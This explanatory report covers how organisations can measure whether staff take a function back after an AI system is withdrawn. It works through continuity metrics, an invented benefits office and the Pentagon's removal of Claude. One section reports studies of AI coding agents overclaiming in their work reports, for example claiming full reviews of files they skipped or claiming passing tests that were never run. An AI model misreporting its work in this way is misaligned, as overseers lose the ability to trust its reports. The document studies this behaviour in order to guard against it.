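# Measuring whether people have successfully taken a function back from an AI system

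## What it means to take a function back from an AI system

An organisation takes a function back from an AI system when its people do the work the AI was doing, without using that AI. The reason may be a breakdown, a security problem, a dispute with the supplier, a regulator's order or a decision that the system is not good enough. Business continuity, the discipline of keeping an organisation going through interruptions, already covers fires, power cuts and failed computers. Losing an AI that makes decisions is less familiar, although such systems are no longer rare. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey in which about three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI, and most of the uses involved some degree of autonomous decision-making.

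An organisation can have the right to switch an AI off and still be unable to do its work the next day. It may own the software outright, or be able to leave its contract at a month's notice, and yet have nobody who can decide a case unaided. Firms routinely name human oversight as their safeguard against AI failure, but Shelby argues that it works only if the human path has staff who stay competent to work without the AI and practise often enough. Where a firm has let the manual process deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", whatever is written in the firm's risk register. The argument rests on stylised cases, so it doesn't show how common fictional fallbacks are.

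One way to find out whether people can take a function back from an AI system is a withdrawal drill, a planned exercise in which the organisation removes the system and people must run the function themselves. There seems to be no established standard for such drills. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes similar experiments, in which one condition temporarily removes the AI tool to test whether the workflow continues safely. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes a related test, in which the AI stays in place but its advice becomes unreliable, and the researchers measure how much of the human task survives and recovers. In the chess part of that work, players' performance with the AI collapsed after its advice became unreliable, but their unaided ability showed no such disruption. A team could therefore do well in a withdrawal drill but badly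 in the week before a real withdrawal, when the AI is going wrong but is still in use.

### The terms, and an invented benefits office

A function is a piece of work with a definable output that others depend on, such as deciding benefit claims. The fallback is the people, rules, records and tools that perform the function after the AI is withdrawn. A function counts as reclaimed when people run it without that AI for a stated period, within stated limits on time, backlog and quality. These are working definitions that no regulator has adopted.

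The definition of "reclaimed" allows staff to use checklists and ordinary software, such as a database or a calculator. Good performance on a single afternoon is not enough to meet it. The definition also requires someone to write down the limits, because without them almost any result could count as a success.

An invented benefits office illustrates the measures. It receives 1,000 claims each working day. An AI decides them all the same day and gets 2% wrong, or 20 claims a day. Before the office used the AI, staff got 4% wrong. The office now holds a ten-day drill with 50 staff. Each person decides 12 claims on day 1, for a total of 600, and one more claim each day after that. The total rises to 650 on day 2, 1,000 on day 9 and 1,050 on day 10, when each person decides 21. Real staff would not improve so steadily, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.

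A manager who looks only at day 10, when people are deciding more claims than arrive, could conclude that the office has taken the function back. A claimant whose file was among the 400 left over on day 1 would disagree. The question can't be settled until the office has stated how long a claim may wait, how many claims may pile up, how many wrong decisions it will accept, and what baseline it is using for comparison.

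### Four outcomes that look alike from outside

Suppose the AI leaves the benefits office and a month later claims are flowing again. Several quite different things could have happened in between.

People may have resumed the function, meaning that staff decide the same range of claims under the same entitlement rules. The function can count as reclaimed only in this case, and only if the results stay within the limits.

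Another AI may have replaced the first. The office signs with a different supplier and claimants notice nothing. Shelby would call the original AI "substitutable", meaning the organisation can switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. This is a good result for continuity, but the office learns nothing from it about its staff, and the same problem may disable both systems. Two suppliers may well be selling the same underlying model, and Shelby warns that a fault in a widely used model would hit every firm relying on it at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in March 2024, raises a similar concern about the widespread adoption of common AI models.

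Staff may have taken back only the essential part of the function. For example, the office may decide claims from people with no money for food and let the rest wait. That may be the right thing to do. Guidance in the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Operational Resilience Instrument 2021* (2021) allows financial firms to resume a degraded service, usually only where the benefits outweigh the harm of keeping the service closed until it is fully repaired. But if staff decide 200 urgent claims a day, the office should report that they have taken back urgent claims, not the whole function. Shelby's category of "degradable" dependencies doesn't make this distinction. It covers any reversion to a reduced or non-AI path, so it includes both staff who do the whole job by hand and staff who do a fifth of it.

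The function may also have stopped until the AI came back. A short stop can be hard to detect. If the AI is away for two days and has spare capacity when it returns, it decides the 2,000 waiting claims along with the new ones, and the monthly figures barely change even though no person decided any claims in its absence. Stopping is sometimes the least harmful choice. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021), addressed to UK banks and insurers, gives the example of a firm that cannot vouch for the integrity of its data. A stop is hard to defend when people are waiting for benefits. Shelby calls a dependency "irreducible" when no viable fallback exists.

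A real withdrawal may mix these outcomes. For example, staff may handle the urgent claims and a second AI may handle the simple ones, while the disputed ones wait. The office then needs a separate result for each group of claims.

### Four measures from continuity planning

Three of the usual measures appear in the *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), which contains recommendations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to federal agencies.

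Maximum tolerable downtime is the total time the responsible official is willing to accept an outage or disruption of a business process, taking all its effects into account. According to NIST, Federal Continuity Directive 1 (February 2008) requires systems that support an agency's essential functions to be able to meet a maximum tolerable downtime of 12 hours or less.

The recovery time objective, or RTO, is the longest that a system resource supporting the process can stay unavailable before the effect on other resources, the process and the maximum tolerable downtime becomes unacceptable. It normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because a restored system still has data to reprocess. If the process can be interrupted for at most 12 hours and reprocessing takes three, the system must be restored within nine. NIST's 2010 example gives notional times for an imaginary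 agency, with RTOs of 12 to 36 hours for servers and desktop computers and maximum tolerable downtimes of 30 to 72 hours for the processes they support.

NIST defines the recovery point objective (RPO) as the point in time before a disruption to which an organisation can recover its data, given the most recent backup. Put as a limit, it is how much recent data the organisation can tolerate losing. NIST's 2010 examples of backup frequency are daily and weekly. An agency that backs up every midnight and loses its system at 11 p.m. has lost 23 hours of data, which meets an RPO of 24 hours but not one of four hours. The RPO is not part of the maximum tolerable downtime, because a system can return within minutes and still have lost a week of data.

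Impact tolerance comes from the UK's financial regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines it as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service", measured by a length of time and any other relevant metrics. An important business service is one that a firm provides to someone outside it and whose disruption could endanger the firm or, in some cases, policyholders or the financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses nearly the same words and sets the limit at the point where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or put the financial system or orderly markets at risk. Both sets of rules took effect on 31 March 2022.

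The two regulators can arrive at different limits for the same service. In a PRA illustration, a firm that holds securities for asset managers judges that six hours of disruption would harm its customers and eight would endanger its own soundness.

*Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024) describes the impact tolerance that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has set for the financial system as a whole. The system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe stress. The committee accepts that, in some incidents, rushing to meet that deadline may do more damage than missing it.

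### Where the measures stop fitting

NIST wrote the recovery time objective (RTO) and the recovery point objective (RPO) for systems that can be restored. Its online glossary defines the RTO in terms of the time that "an information system's components" may spend in recovery. A repaired server handles as many transactions as it did before it broke, and a mirrored site, the most expensive precaution NIST describes, is technically identical to the original. A single time is enough to describe the recovery of such equipment, since the system is down before that time and up after it.

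In the benefits office, staff replace the AI and work more slowly, and there is no single moment when the function is restored. It could be day 1, when the staff decided their first claim, or day 9, when their output caught up with the arrivals. If restoring the function means matching what the AI provided, with every claim decided the same day and 2% wrong, they may never have restored it. Whether the office met an RTO of "five days" would depend on which of these it had in mind, and the RTO doesn't specify one.

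The RPO also fails because it measures only missing data, and after a withdrawal the data may be complete but wrong. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that keeps answering every application promptly while its applicants gradually change and its scores become less accurate. Every availability measure stays normal. If the lender then removes the model, it has lost no records and so meets any RPO, but its staff inherit months of doubtful decisions. They need to know the trusted point, the latest moment up to which they can rely on the AI's records and decisions.

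NIST's guide expressly leaves the continuity of business processes to other plans, and it describes manual working as "typically acceptable for only short-term disruptions". The last phase of a NIST contingency plan returns the system to normal operation. After a real withdrawal, the system may never return to normal operation, and the manual work is then the new arrangement.

Maximum tolerable downtime and impact tolerance transfer more easily because they apply to a process or service, not to a machine. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint paper with the PRA and the FCA, describes the change in policy as a shift from the resilience of individual systems to the continuity of the services firms provide to outsiders. Impact tolerance can also cover quality. Shelby argues that firms should extend their tolerances to cover correctness, and the PRA's text already does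 this in part, since a service that continues with insufficient integrity is outside its tolerance. By that standard, a benefits office that decided 1,000 claims a day by guessing would be outside its tolerance.

A firm can still stay within its impact tolerance by switching to a second AI, because the regulators ask whether the service continued and do not require people to run it. The UK rules also apply only to financial firms, so a benefits office can adopt the idea but does not have to.

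### Payment screening, a function that people never did by hand

The definition of "reclaimed" assumes that people could do the work in principle. That assumption is harder to defend for payment screening, in which a bank checks each payment, before it goes out, for signs of fraud or a recipient under sanctions. At a large bank, this happens at machine speed. The partial failure of Visa Europe's card system in June 2018 gives some idea of the volumes, since the Bank of England reports that 5.2 million transactions failed to process correctly. The Bank of England names manual processing as one workaround when automated systems are impaired.

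People cannot process every payment manually. A reviewer who needs two minutes per payment can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so a hypothetical bank with a million payments a day would need about 4,170 reviewers. If "reclaimed" means that a person looks at each payment, the bank can never reclaim this function. "Taking back" is also the wrong phrase for work that people never did.

A looser reading is more useful. The fallback includes tools, so the bank could use a rules engine, a program that applies fixed conditions written by people, such as holding any payment to a name on a list. People then decide what to do with the payments it holds. If it holds 0.5% of the million daily payments, reviewers must make 5,000 decisions a day, which takes 21 people. If its rules are cruder and it holds 2%, the bank needs 84, so the number of trained people it must keep depends on the quality of an old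 piece of software.

This can count as people running the function, provided they do more than watch the engine. They should be able to explain why it held a payment, change a rule that works badly, and notice when bad payments are getting through. If the engine runs unattended, the bank has replaced one machine with another and learned more about its software than about its staff.

The stated limits should include speed. The Financial Policy Committee's deadline for critical payments is the end of the due date, which leaves a reviewer hours to look at a held payment, but a shopper at a till cannot wait that long. So the bank might take back the screening of large transfers and find that, for card purchases, it can only let the engine decide alone, refuse payments or let them through unscreened. It should report the results for transfers and card purchases separately.

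This looseness is risky because a bank that chooses its reading after the drill can nearly always find one under which it passed. The bank therefore has to fix the output, the permitted tools and the time limits beforehand. It also needs a working rules engine. Shelby gives the example of a firm that replaced its rules engine for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. If the firm has since scrapped the engine and kept no other way to monitor transactions without AI, the 21 reviewers have nothing to work with. Shelby advises firms either to invest in a fallback, such as a maintained set of rules, or to accept openly that a critical service cannot run without the model.

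## How long it takes people to resume the work

Time to resume is the time from the AI's withdrawal until people reach a stated level of acceptable output and hold it. People who take over from an AI usually start slowly and speed up, so the result depends on the level chosen, and the organisation should set it before the drill starts. It should also time each stage separately, because a delay in getting permissions needs a different remedy from a delay in learning the work.

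### The stages between withdrawal and steady output

The time to resume the work runs from when the AI stops doing it. A log of the AI's decisions is a better source for that date than the order to stop using the AI, because months can pass between the order and the last use.

Next, staff notice that the AI has gone, or someone tells them. In an announced drill this takes no time, so the drill can't measure how long it would take in a real breakdown. It may take hours, for example if the AI works through claims overnight and nobody looks at the queue until lunchtime. If the AI keeps running but goes wrong, the delay in noticing comes before the withdrawal, so it adds to the doubtful decisions that staff inherit, not to the time to resume. Somebody also needs the authority to end the AI's use. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* points out that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody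 is allowed to pause the system or redirect a case.

The people resuming the work then need access and permissions, however skilled they are. Staff who have spent two years supervising an AI may be able to open a claim but not decide it. The accounts of those who once decided claims may have lapsed, and the payment system may accept instructions only from the AI's account. Fixing these problems often depends on one or two people who can approve a change, and *Human Resilience in the AI Era* warns that under real pressure the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere.

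The fourth stage ends with the first correct output. Someone has to check that it is correct, because staff can issue a wrong decision as quickly as a right one. A correct first decision proves that a claim can get from the queue to the claimant without the AI, but it proves little else, because one experienced person could produce it alone.

In the last stage, output climbs to the stated level and stays there.

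Suppose the AI in the benefits office breaks down at nine on a Monday morning. Staff notice at one o'clock. They can read the claims but can't decide them until their permissions arrive on Wednesday morning. From then on they work exactly as they did in the drill. They reach 1,000 claims a day on the eleventh working day after the breakdown, compared with the ninth in the drill. Since the staff were no slower once they started, the office would gain more by approving their permissions in advance than by training them further. A manager who sees only the total might pay for the training instead.

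### Where to stop the clock

In the drill, the office switches the AI off at nine on the first morning, when the staff already have access. Each person handles 12 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 40 minutes, so the first decisions are ready at 9:40. The time to resume measured over the same ten days varies widely with the choice of end point.

| End point | Time to resume |
|---|---|
| First claim decided | 40 minutes |
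| 60% of normal output (600 claims a day) | Day 1 |
| 80% of normal output (800 claims a day) | Day 5 |
| 100% of normal output (1,000 claims a day) | Day 9 |
| 1,000 correct decisions a day, if staff get 4% wrong | Day 10 |
| 100% of normal output on five working days in a row | Not shown within the ten days |

If the office had set a target of "one day", it could report success on the first two lines and would have failed on all the others, even though the staff and the claims are the same on every line.

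The fifth line differs from the fourth because the definition requires acceptable output. If staff make mistakes at the same rate as before the AI arrived, they get 960 of the 1,000 claims they decide on day 9 right, and 1,008 of the 1,050 they decide on day 10. An office that counts all decisions will therefore report a slightly faster recovery than one that counts only correct decisions, and will encourage its staff to hurry.

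The last line has no result because the drill was too short. Output reached 1,000 on day 9 and stayed above it on day 10, but the rule requires five days. The office can say only that its staff hadn't met the rule by the end of day 10, not that they failed. If the drill had continued and output had stayed at 1,000 or more through day 13, the office would have confirmed the result that day and reported a time to resume of nine days, because the successful run began on day 9.

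A rule about consecutive days can be stricter than it looks. Suppose staff can do the work, but each day there is a one in ten chance that illness or a batch of difficult claims pulls the total below 1,000. The chance of five good days in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a capable team would miss the target in about two weeks out of five. The office could instead require an average of 1,000 over five days, so that better days could make up for a bad one. The drill was too short under that rule too, since its last five days averaged 950.

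The best end point for reporting the time to resume is a sustained level of performance, because other people depend on the function every day and a single decided claim or good day does little for them. The times to earlier end points are still worth recording because they show how long each stage took.

### Work recovery time

Continuity planners call part of this interval work recovery time. It is the time staff need, after technicians have restored a system, to check its data, enter whatever it lost and get the process going again. In the earlier example of a process that can stop for at most 12 hours, the three hours of reprocessing are work recovery time.

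After a withdrawal no one restores the AI, so the closest equivalent to having the system running again is the moment when staff have the case files, permissions and tools they need. In the benefits office that moment comes at nine on the first morning, and work recovery time runs from then until day 9. The technical part takes no time and the human part takes almost two working weeks, which reverses the usual proportions. A report that "the case system was available to staff throughout" would be true, but it would leave out the delay for a claimant who waited a week.

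Planners of ordinary work recovery also assume that staff will return to the job they were doing before the interruption, at their usual speed. In the benefits office, staff return to a job they may not have done for years, and they get faster with practice. A planner who estimates the length of this stage from an old computer failure will therefore probably guess too low. Planners also differ on whether work recovery time includes clearing the backlog. Here it doesn't, since staff can reach 1,000 claims a day while hundreds of older ones are still waiting.

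### Drivers who take over from automation

People also take over from machines in partly automated cars. The car drives itself until it meets something it can't handle, then alerts the driver to take the wheel. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, measure takeover time and takeover quality. Takeover time is usually the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Takeover quality is how well the driver then controls the car, for example whether the driver stays in the lane, how hard they brake and how close they come to other vehicles.

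Takeover time and takeover quality can give opposite results. A driver who grabs the wheel at once and swerves into the next lane has a short takeover time but a bad takeover, while a driver who looks at the road for a moment longer may steer smoothly round the obstacle. In the benefits office, takeover time corresponds to the first claim decided at 9:40. It is the easiest thing to measure but the least informative, and a manager who rewards it may get quick, poor decisions.

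Takeover times from the car research don't carry over to office work. A driver takes over in seconds, while the benefits office needs days. The driver already has a licence, a wheel and a view of the road, so nobody has to grant access. In the office, 50 people have to divide the work and agree on how to treat similar cases, and unfinished claims pile up while they get ready. Mistakes can also take longer to notice, because a driver can see the car drifting out of its lane, but a wrong decision on a claim may not come to light until the claimant appeals. The car research is useful to an office mainly as an example of recording speed and quality together.

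### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed the AI model Claude from its systems after a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. On the same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

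Even notifying people took time. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the internal order on 6 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that it went out to senior leaders the following Monday, ten days after the President's announcement, and gave them 180 days to remove the technology. Contracting officers then had 30 days to notify Pentagon contractors, according to *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. A contractor notified on the last of those days had about five months left to remove Claude from its defence work and certify the removal.

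Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical activities with "no viable alternative", which is close to Shelby's description of an irreducible dependency. A unit that applied had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. An organisation planning a drill could also let teams request exemptions, since a list of those that did would show where staff doubt that they can manage.

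Officials and contractors expected the change to be slow. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's work on data and AI, expected in mid-March to need over a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran. One contractor told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that recertifying the systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system would take 12 to 18 months. All of this time goes to access and permissions, before anyone produces work with the new arrangement.

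Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, shows why the contractors were cautious. Palantir, which runs it, had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of its prompts and workflows. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to put in another model and rebuild parts of the software.

An unnamed official told Reuters that staff were now doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets for information, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This is the only report of manual work in the published accounts of the removal cited here. The official gave no figures for the number of tasks, the extra time they took or the quality of the answers. A withdrawal drill would collect these figures.

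Other staff put the change off. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues as "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Some users may have become more reliant on Anthropic during the phase-out. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that Pentagon employees kept using Claude throughout the dispute, including the Mythos models (republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Anthropic had released the first Mythos model in April, more than a month after the order to stop.

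### How the removal ended

The six months ended in late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". In October a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

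By that account, the removal took between seven and eight months, which was more than a month past the deadline but well under Saunders's 12 to 18 months. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because his figure was for certifying a whole new system, but much of the actual work may have been putting a new model into an old system.

It is hard to say exactly when the Pentagon stopped using Claude, and without that date nobody can measure how long people took to resume the work. The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use a week before the Pentagon's statement, in research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They described it as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had moved months earlier. On 20 November Michael gave a narrower answer than the spokesperson had. Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all,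 he replied that it wasn't for "war activities", for supply-chain activities or for the things that Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer left open whether the Pentagon was using Claude for anything else.

For the most part, the Pentagon replaced one AI with others. According to Harris and Cho, it had agreed by 1 May to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Michael said that the department's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and that its first aim was now to have several. In Shelby's terms, the Pentagon made Claude substitutable, but it did not try to prepare its analysts to work without any model. There is no sign in the reports that it tested whether they could.

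The seven or eight months therefore measure how long the Pentagon took to stop using Claude, which was working for most of that period, and not how long people took to resume the work. Time to resume would begin with the last use of Claude and end when analysts, working without any such model, produced intelligence briefs at a stated rate and standard. The Pentagon could have measured this for a single team by switching off every model for a fortnight. The removal is better evidence about the early stages, since it shows how long a large organisation can take to tell everyone, approve the alternatives and stop using the model.

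It is also unclear whether the replacements brought output back to its old level. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. A contractor had complained to Reuters in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither Michael nor the contractor offered measurements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much as four hours on government systems, where the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform could not yet build agents or work inside an email inbox. The remark is more about missing features than the loss of Claude, but it illustrates that staff can have a tool long before they can get much done with it.

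The case is still in court. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, and on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which allows the Pentagon to keep Claude off its systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the rest of the government has strengthened its ties with Anthropic. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes an agreement of 27 October that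 gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude.

So Claude may yet return to the Pentagon. In March some military users were already preparing to go back to it, and contractors were weighing whether to remove it in a way that would make it quick to restore. Staff in a withdrawal drill have even more reason to wait for the AI, because they know the date it will come back. In the benefits office, they could decide the easy claims, leave the hard ones for the AI and reach 1,000 a day well before day 9. The office can prevent this by having staff take claims in the order they arrive, with exceptions only for urgent need.

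## Unfinished cases and doubtful decisions that people inherit

Staff who take over from an AI have to deal with the work it left behind as well as the new claims. Some cases are half finished, and some decisions that look finished may be wrong. The recovery point objective (RPO) covers little of this, because it concerns only the age of the last usable copy of the data. The benefits office also has to ask which cases are half done, what the AI has promised to outsiders, whether the reasons for its decisions are on file, and up to what date staff can trust those decisions.

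Suppose the AI breaks down at noon. That morning it asked several employers for payslips, and staff who can't see the requests will send them again. It also approved some claims on condition that the claimant sends a missing form by the end of the month. If the condition appears only in an email or a chat log, staff who open the case file won't find it, and they may stop a payment the office had promised. Before a drill, the office should therefore list every channel the AI can use to write to people outside the office. Missing reasons also create extra work, because a person who doubts a refusal recorded without reasons has to decide the claim from scratch.

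### How far back the trusted point lies

Staff need to check whatever the AI did after the trusted point, the last moment up to which they can rely on its work. In an ordinary outage, that point is usually minutes before the AI stopped. If a power cut stops the AI at noon, staff can keep the morning's decisions and check only the claims it was working on then. When an organisation withdraws an AI because it suspects misconduct, or because the AI has slowly got worse, the trusted point may be weeks before the withdrawal.

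Slow degradation has happened to a widely used model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's dates for one of them, which affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. If the benefits office had been using the model over those 23 weekdays, it would have had 23,000 decisions in doubt. Most would have been fine, but the office couldn't have known which ones weren't unless Anthropic could identify the affected requests.

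Suspected misconduct is worse because the AI's records may also be false. An AI that approved claims without reading the evidence may also have recorded that it read it. The behaviour may have started long before anyone noticed it, so a cautious office would trust the AI's work only up to the last independent check it passed, not up to the date of the first suspicion.

Staff can also search for the trusted point by deciding a sample of old claims again. If the AI normally gets 2% of claims wrong, 100 claims from a normal day should contain about two errors, and 100 from a day when a fault had raised the rate to 8% should contain about eight. If the office treats any day with six or more errors as suspect, it will wrongly suspect a normal day about 1.5% of the time and miss a day at 8% about 18% of the time. A fault that raises the rate only to 2.5% adds about one error per 200 claims, which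 is too few for samples of this size to show when the fault began. The office would need other evidence, such as the date of the last software update. Monitoring the AI for silent degradation while it is in use would leave staff with less to search for afterwards.

In a drill, nothing has gone wrong with the AI, so the organiser has to choose and announce a trusted point. If the benefits office sets it three working days back, staff inherit 3,000 past decisions to re-examine, on top of the 1,000 new claims that arrive each day. At the AI's usual error rate, about 60 of those 3,000 decisions are wrong. If re-examining a decision takes 40 minutes, as long as deciding a claim on the first day, the work takes 2,000 hours, or five full days for all 50 staff, and new claims wait longer in the meantime.

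Good records can reduce the number of decisions staff have to re-examine. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, recommend that the record of an AI agent's work show at least which model or agent did it, which version of the background information it had, which tools it used and what people changed by hand. Suppose the records show that only a recently updated version of the AI is suspect and that it decided 400 of the 1,000 claims each day. Over three days, staff then have 1,200 decisions to re-examine instead of 3,000. They should start with the refusals, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food.

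### Whether to believe the AI's own notes

An organisation that plans a withdrawal can have the AI write handover notes for the people who will replace it. If the organisation is withdrawing the AI because of misconduct or degradation, the notes come from a system it no longer trusts.

Such notes can mislead even when nobody suspects a fault. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and compared each final report with a log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had not looked at every file, even though reading a single line counted as looking at a file. In 80.4% of those runs, the report claimed a full review or did not mention the files the agent had skipped.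 *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real software projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained no test run.

These rates may not hold for benefit claims, but the same remedy applies. Staff can compare the AI's notes with a log that the AI did not write. If they don't have time to check every case, they should start with those marked as finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where AI agents built and improved other agents, nine final reports that claimed completion contradicted the record, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an admission of unfinished work deserves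 more trust than a claim of success.

An honest note can also leave out something important because its writer had not yet worked it out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this in 56 small artificial worlds with hidden rules. Eight agents played one attempt each and passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory learned in four attempts. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference. Writing each note from the full record of all attempts, instead of from the previous note, helped far more and recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. The benefits office should therefore keep the original logs and never rely on a summary of older summaries.

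Full logs can take staff too long to read. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents in the middle of a task and had other agents take over. Successors given the full log needed 57% to 59% fewer steps than those given only the files, and successors given notes needed 20% to 46% fewer. But the successors' opening instructions had a median length of 87,000 characters with the log and about 10,000 with notes. An AI can read 87,000 characters almost at once, but a person needs about an hour, which is longer than the 40 minutes it takes to decide a claim from scratch. Staff will usually do better with a short note and a searchable log for checking the note's main statements.

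### Measuring the inherited work

To measure the inherited work, the office needs to know how many past decisions must be re-examined, what share of open cases a person can continue from the record alone, and how many minutes a person needs to reconstruct each of the other open cases.

Suppose the AI stops at noon with 200 claims half done. The office picks 40 at random and gives each to a staff member who has only the record to work from. A colleague then checks the result against the original documents. If staff continue 28 of the 40 correctly, the success rate is 70%, but because the sample is small, the true rate for all 200 could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. If the other 12 take an average of 25 minutes each to reconstruct, the office can expect to spend about 25 hours reconstructing about 60 of the 200 claims. When reconstruction takes longer than 40 minutes, starting again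 is quicker for the office, but the claimant may have to send the same documents twice.

The colleague's check is necessary because a person can receive a complete record and misunderstand it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) cites Microsoft's Copilot Studio, in which an AI can pass a customer and the conversation history to a human representative. The product's documentation doesn't describe any test of whether the representative has understood that history.

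The benefits office could also find out why staff couldn't continue a case by scoring them separately on finding the relevant evidence and on continuing the task correctly, as *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) does for AI successors. It could then tell whether it needed better records or better-trained staff. The organiser could also put false statements into the notes of a few closed cases and count how many of the statements staff catch, much as Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their files.

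Estimates of how long these cases take people to resolve have to come from timing people. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a disputed claim in an agent's report took an average of 12.7 minutes, but they counted only the agent's recorded working time, not the user's.

### Takeoverability

Wang and Liu use the word "takeoverability" for a related property of organisations in which people direct AI agents, mainly software organisations where one person has the final say on whether to accept the remaining risk of a change. Takeoverability describes whether someone who formally takes over that responsibility can identify the current approved version of the system, get the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents, restore service and take on the required responsibilities. Wang and Liu distinguish this from the ability to continue safely, or wait in a controlled state, while the person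 in charge is temporarily away.

A new person who replaces another person may go on using the same agents, so an organisation could score well on takeoverability and still be unable to work without AI. Wang and Liu come closer to the purpose of a withdrawal drill when they ask for systems to be "human-takeoverable", meaning that people can stop, reproduce, roll back, hand over and recover the agents' tasks.

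They also propose a blind takeover test, in which a qualified person who has had no part in the daily work tries to find the approved version, stop the agents, install a repair, restore service, explain how the system is built and assume responsibility for it. The researchers would record whether the takeover succeeded, how long it took, how long it took to regain permissions, and how many undocumented dependencies were found. The benefits office could run a version with a caseworker from another office. An undocumented dependency might be a list of recent deaths that the AI fetched from another department every night and that nobody else knew about.

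Wang and Liu predict that organisations with higher takeoverability will transfer responsibility faster and recover with fewer resources, but they have not tested this prediction. Their test also requires an approved version, which in their framework includes only changes that the responsible people have accepted. The benefits office's AI issues decisions that take effect without anyone accepting them, so the last decision a responsible person approved may be months old.

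### How well recovery tools have worked

The software that runs AI agents often includes tools for undoing or resuming their work, and an office might hope these will deal with the doubtful decisions. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence, up to 9 November 2026, on how such tools perform in 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses (programs that let a model act on a user's computer), 12 runtimes that keep agents working over long periods, and 12 research prototypes.

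Hapuarachchi's survey graded eight recovery mechanisms in each system on a five-step scale: not found, documented, demonstrated, measured in a paper or benchmark, and used in a real run. Two AI models graded all the systems independently and agreed on 298 of the 400 grades. Other AI agents settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade against the evidence. Where someone had reported real use, the survey also recorded whether the run recovered.

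All 128 reports of real use came from the 38 harnesses and runtimes, with at most one report for each mechanism in each system. The run recovered fully in 19 reports, partly in 54 and not at all in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10.

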